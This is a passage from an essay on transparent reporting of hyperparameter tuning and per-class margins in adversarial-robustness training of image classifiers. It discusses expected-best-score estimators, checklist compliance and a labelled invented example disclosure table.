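Dodge and colleagues' own checklist is more specific about tuning. Authors who searched for hyperparameter settings should report the range searched for each hyperparameter, the best configuration, the number of trials, the search method and the criterion for choosing the best configuration. Authors who tuned ten margins by hand would therefore have to report a range and a chosen value for each. The checklist works less well for a method like CFA, where researchers tune λ₁ and λ₂ and a formula produces the margins. They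 could report both constants without reporting any of the margins.

The number of runs can also be misleading when the researcher picks the best value for each class separately, because a few runs then cover a huge number of combinations.

These ideas have spread to other language-processing venues. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for several of them, based its checklist largely on those of NeurIPS and Dodge and colleagues. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* includes the corresponding validation score for every test score. Validation scores would be useful for checking worst-class claims, because a test score far above the validation score can be a sign that researchers chose settings using the test set.

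### How the best score grows with tuning

To show how a method's best score depends on its tuning budget, Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the expected best validation score after n random tries, for every n up to the number of tries the authors made. They estimate it as

Σ v · [ P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P is the share of completed runs with a score V in the given range. The best of n runs scores at most v only if all n do, so the formula raises this share to the power n. The formula uses completed runs, so it needs no extra training.

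Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate tends to be too low. It treats the same try as though the researcher could draw it more than once, which makes the highest scores appear less often than they should. Their alternative averages the best score over every possible set of n different tries:

Σ V₍ⱼ₎ · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

Here B is the total number of tries, V₍ⱼ₎ is the j-th lowest score, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

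The earlier invented comparison had a baseline and a new method with five configurations each. Treating those configurations as random tries gives these expected best scores:

| Tries | Baseline, Dodge | Baseline, Tang | New method, Dodge | New method, Tang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.4% | 49.4% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 50.8% |

In that example, the new method led after one or two tries only because of the order in which the team tried the configurations. Averaged over all orders, the baseline leads from the start. This averaging is an advantage of the curve, since readers cannot check the order a team used.

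The bias can change a conclusion. In simulations with 25 tries, Tang and colleagues found that the original formula ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher once n reached 20. With 50 tries, the usual resampling method gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time at n = 20. The curve is most reliable when n is well below the number of tries.

Dodge and colleagues also used their method to estimate how much tuning published results had required. For BiDAF, a question-answering model whose original paper reported no tuning budget, they needed about 55 tries and 18 GPU days before the expected best score matched the published one.

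Robustness researchers could draw the same curve for worst-class accuracy on validation images. They would have to choose configurations at random, so the curve doesn't work for settings tuned by hand. Comparing two methods with the same number of tries may also be unfair, as Dodge and colleagues acknowledge, because people already know which hyperparameter ranges suit a popular method.

### Do researchers follow the standards?

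The most direct evidence comes from language processing. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers with experiments from EMNLP 2018, a major conference in that field:

| Item | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Data splits | 92% |
| At least some of the best settings | 74% |
| Code | 30% |
| Validation accuracy | 24% |
| Search method | 14% |
| Number of tries | 10% |
| Ranges searched | 8% |

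None of the 50 papers reported everything on the list. Most gave their final settings, but only four (8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%) described the search that produced them. The sample is small, but this difference is too large to be sampling error. Practice has probably improved since conferences started requiring checklists. No comparable count seems to exist for robustness papers.

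In robustness research, a much smaller review in Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026) rated the reproducibility of nine sources on adversarial testing. Four received the top rating, which means that their code, data and configuration files are all available. These four include Croce and Hein's AutoAttack paper and RobustBench. Three sources received the middle rating, including Li and colleagues' study of instability in TRADES, and two received the lowest.

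The ratings are one person's judgement of what each team released, and Talluri doesn't describe rerunning any of it. A scale like this would also miss serious problems such as the bug in Sabre's released code. None of the nine sources proposes a per-class training method.

Talluri also lists eight assumptions that researchers rely on without testing, including that the models on leaderboards match the published code. He rates the risk as low to medium. The 2026 replication found that a paper and its code described different attacks, which is a reason to take the risk seriously.

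### Class scores can't replace class settings

If researchers published the robustness of every class, would anyone still need the settings? Shah and colleagues show how much can be learned from results alone. Their GF-Score starts with a guarantee for each image x:

g(x) = √(π/2) · max( p_y − highest other p, 0 )

Here p_y is the model's score for the correct class, and the other p values are its scores for the remaining classes. A class's score is the average of g over its images. Every image belongs to exactly one class, so the weighted average of the class scores equals the overall score.

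They applied this to 17 CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models from RobustBench. The weakest class for every CIFAR-10 model was either "cat" or "dog". Two ImageNet models scored 0.000 on "viaduct", so they offered practically no guarantee for that class even though their overall scores were well above zero.

The result for any single model is less certain. With 1,000 images per class, Shah and colleagues can guarantee each CIFAR-10 class score only to within 0.069, so two classes must differ by more than 0.138 before their order is certain. The weakest class is not that far below the next in any of the 17 models. The general pattern is still convincing, because the guarantee is deliberately cautious and the same two animals come last every time. But a class score needs an interval, especially when a paper makes a claim about the worst class.

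Readers can calculate per-class scores from a released model, but they can't work out its training margins from those scores. A low score for "cat" could mean that its margin was too small or too large, or that "cat" is hard at any margin. With TRADES, CFA's smaller margins for hard classes and DAFA's larger ones led to almost the same worst-class accuracy. Someone who saw only the class results couldn't tell which method was used or reproduce it.

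The GF-Score also has its own setting, a temperature that divides the model's raw scores before p is calculated. Shah and colleagues tuned it separately for each dataset, to 2.70 for CIFAR-10 and 0.10 for ImageNet. For one model, changing the temperature from the default of 1 lowered the overall score from 0.526 to 0.330. They report both tuned temperatures, and without them the tuned scores would be very hard to compare with anyone else's.

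### A model disclosure

A team using a CFA-style rule with TRADES could report the following. The formulas and constants come from CFA, and the rest of the experiment is invented. None of these standards specifically names the items marked "Added". Each of those items is listed with the problem that justifies including it.

| Item | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | ε_k = (λ₁ + t_k) · ε and β_k = (λ₂ + t_k) · β, updated every epoch | NeurIPS |
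| Meaning of t_k | Robust accuracy on class k's training images under 10-step PGD | Added: a later paper described CFA as using validation images |
| Constants | λ₁ = 0.3, λ₂ = 0.5, ε = 8/255, β = 6 | NeurIPS, Dodge and colleagues |
| Class values | Table below, plus a file with every epoch of every run | Added: FRL's two formulas give different margins |
| Choice of constants | Random search, λ₁ and λ₂ from 0.1 to 0.9; highest sum of overall and worst-class robust accuracy on 5,000 held-out training images | NeurIPS, Dodge and colleagues |
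| Attack used for tuning | Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, plus Square Attack | Added: PGD-10 favoured the worst β for TRADES on CIFAR-100 |
| Tuning budget | 12 configurations, 36 GPU hours, no discarded runs | NeurIPS, Dodge and colleagues |
| Checkpoint rule | Same criterion and images as for the constants | Added: worst-class accuracy can change by almost 5 points in two epochs |
| Test attack | AutoAttack at 8/255 for every class | Carlini and colleagues |
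| Seeds | Five; worst-class accuracy of 25.0%, 23.4%, 27.1%, 21.8% and 25.7% | NeurIPS for the spread; added: every run, because averages can hide unstable ones |
| Class results | Table below, with 95% intervals | Added: overall accuracy hides weak classes |
| Tuned baseline | TRADES with a shared margin and β, 12 configurations, 36 GPU hours; worst-class accuracy of 22.6%, 20.3%, 24.8%, 21.5% and 22.8% | Dodge and colleagues for stating the budget; added: making it equal |
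| Control | TRADES with the average margin (7.2/255) and average β (6.6) for every class | Added: CFA's constants also change the average margin |
| Source of the values | Training code writes the settings file | Added: papers and code can disagree |

The held-out set has 500 images per class, compared with CFA's 100. This more than halves the standard error.

These are the class settings and results for the first run:

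| Class | Margin, epoch 50 | Margin, epoch 100 | Margin, epoch 112 (reported) | β, epoch 112 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 6.4/255 | 6.8/255 | 7.6/255 | 6.9 | 58% ± 3.1 |
| Automobile | 7.4/255 | 7.8/255 | 8.6/255 | 7.7 | 70% ± 2.8 |
| Bird | 4.8/255 | 5.2/255 | 6.0/255 | 5.7 | 34% ± 2.9 |
| Cat | 3.8/255 | 4.2/255 | 5.2/255 | 5.1 | 25% ± 2.7 |
| Deer | 4.6/255 | 5.0/255 | 6.0/255 | 5.7 | 32% ± 2.9 |
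| Dog | 5.0/255 | 5.4/255 | 6.2/255 | 5.9 | 38% ± 3.0 |
| Frog | 6.4/255 | 6.8/255 | 7.7/255 | 7.0 | 52% ± 3.1 |
| Horse | 6.8/255 | 7.2/255 | 8.0/255 | 7.2 | 58% ± 3.1 |
| Ship | 6.9/255 | 7.4/255 | 8.2/255 | 7.3 | 62% ± 3.0 |
| Truck | 6.7/255 | 7.2/255 | 8.2/255 | 7.3 | 62% ± 3.0 |

The intervals measure only the variation from the choice of test images, while the five seeds show the variation between training runs. NeurIPS asks authors to say which kind of variation an error bar measures, and the two are easy to confuse here.

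The new method averages 24.6% on the worst class, and the tuned baseline averages 22.4%. With these details reported, a reader can see that the lead of 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, is promising but not conclusive. If the team had published only its best run and the baseline's worst, the lead would have been 6.8 points.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Some researchers may feel that releasing the code is enough. Carlini and colleagues give the best argument for this view, which is that a conference paper has too little space for every detail, so the code is the definitive reference. They also mention an earlier study in which rebuilding defences took five times as long as evaluating them. Released code would have saved much of that time.

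Code is more useful than a table to someone who wants to rerun an experiment. But the code often doesn't contain the values, because researchers type them into the command that starts a run. CFA's public instructions, for example, omit the constants for TRADES. Code can also stop working within a few years, and it can contain mistakes. If the paper lists the margins, readers can notice when the code produces different ones.

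A table of margins is necessary even when readers could regenerate them from a formula, because published formulas contain errors. FRL's update was published in two versions, and one line of final margins would have shown which one Xu and colleagues used. DAFA computes its weights once, so the complete record is ten numbers.

Few people read long appendices. NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to look at supplementary material, and it limits the main text of a submission to nine pages. The main text therefore needs one sentence on per-class settings, such as "Training margins differ by class, from 5.2/255 for cat to 8.6/255 for automobile, with a mean of 7.2/255." Reviewers can then see that the margins differ and which classes have the smallest and largest. The full table can go in the appendix for the few people who try to repeat the work.

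The most serious objection is the amount of computing required. Most of the disclosure needs no extra computing because it records runs that have already taken place, but the extra seeds, the tuned baseline and the control require new runs. Twelve configurations and five final runs would take about 33 hours on CIFAR-10 at the speed of PGD training with weight averaging in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and the baseline would take about another 33. Many university groups could manage that, but far fewer could do it on ImageNet. NeurIPS accepts heavy computing requirements as a valid reason for leaving out error bars.

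Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, more tuning for the winner wouldn't reverse the result. A team with little computing power could therefore run its own method with default constants and use its computing time to tune the baseline. If it can run each method only once, it can still publish the model and report its robustness, but it has little basis for claiming that the per-class settings caused a gain of 2 or 3 points on the worst class.
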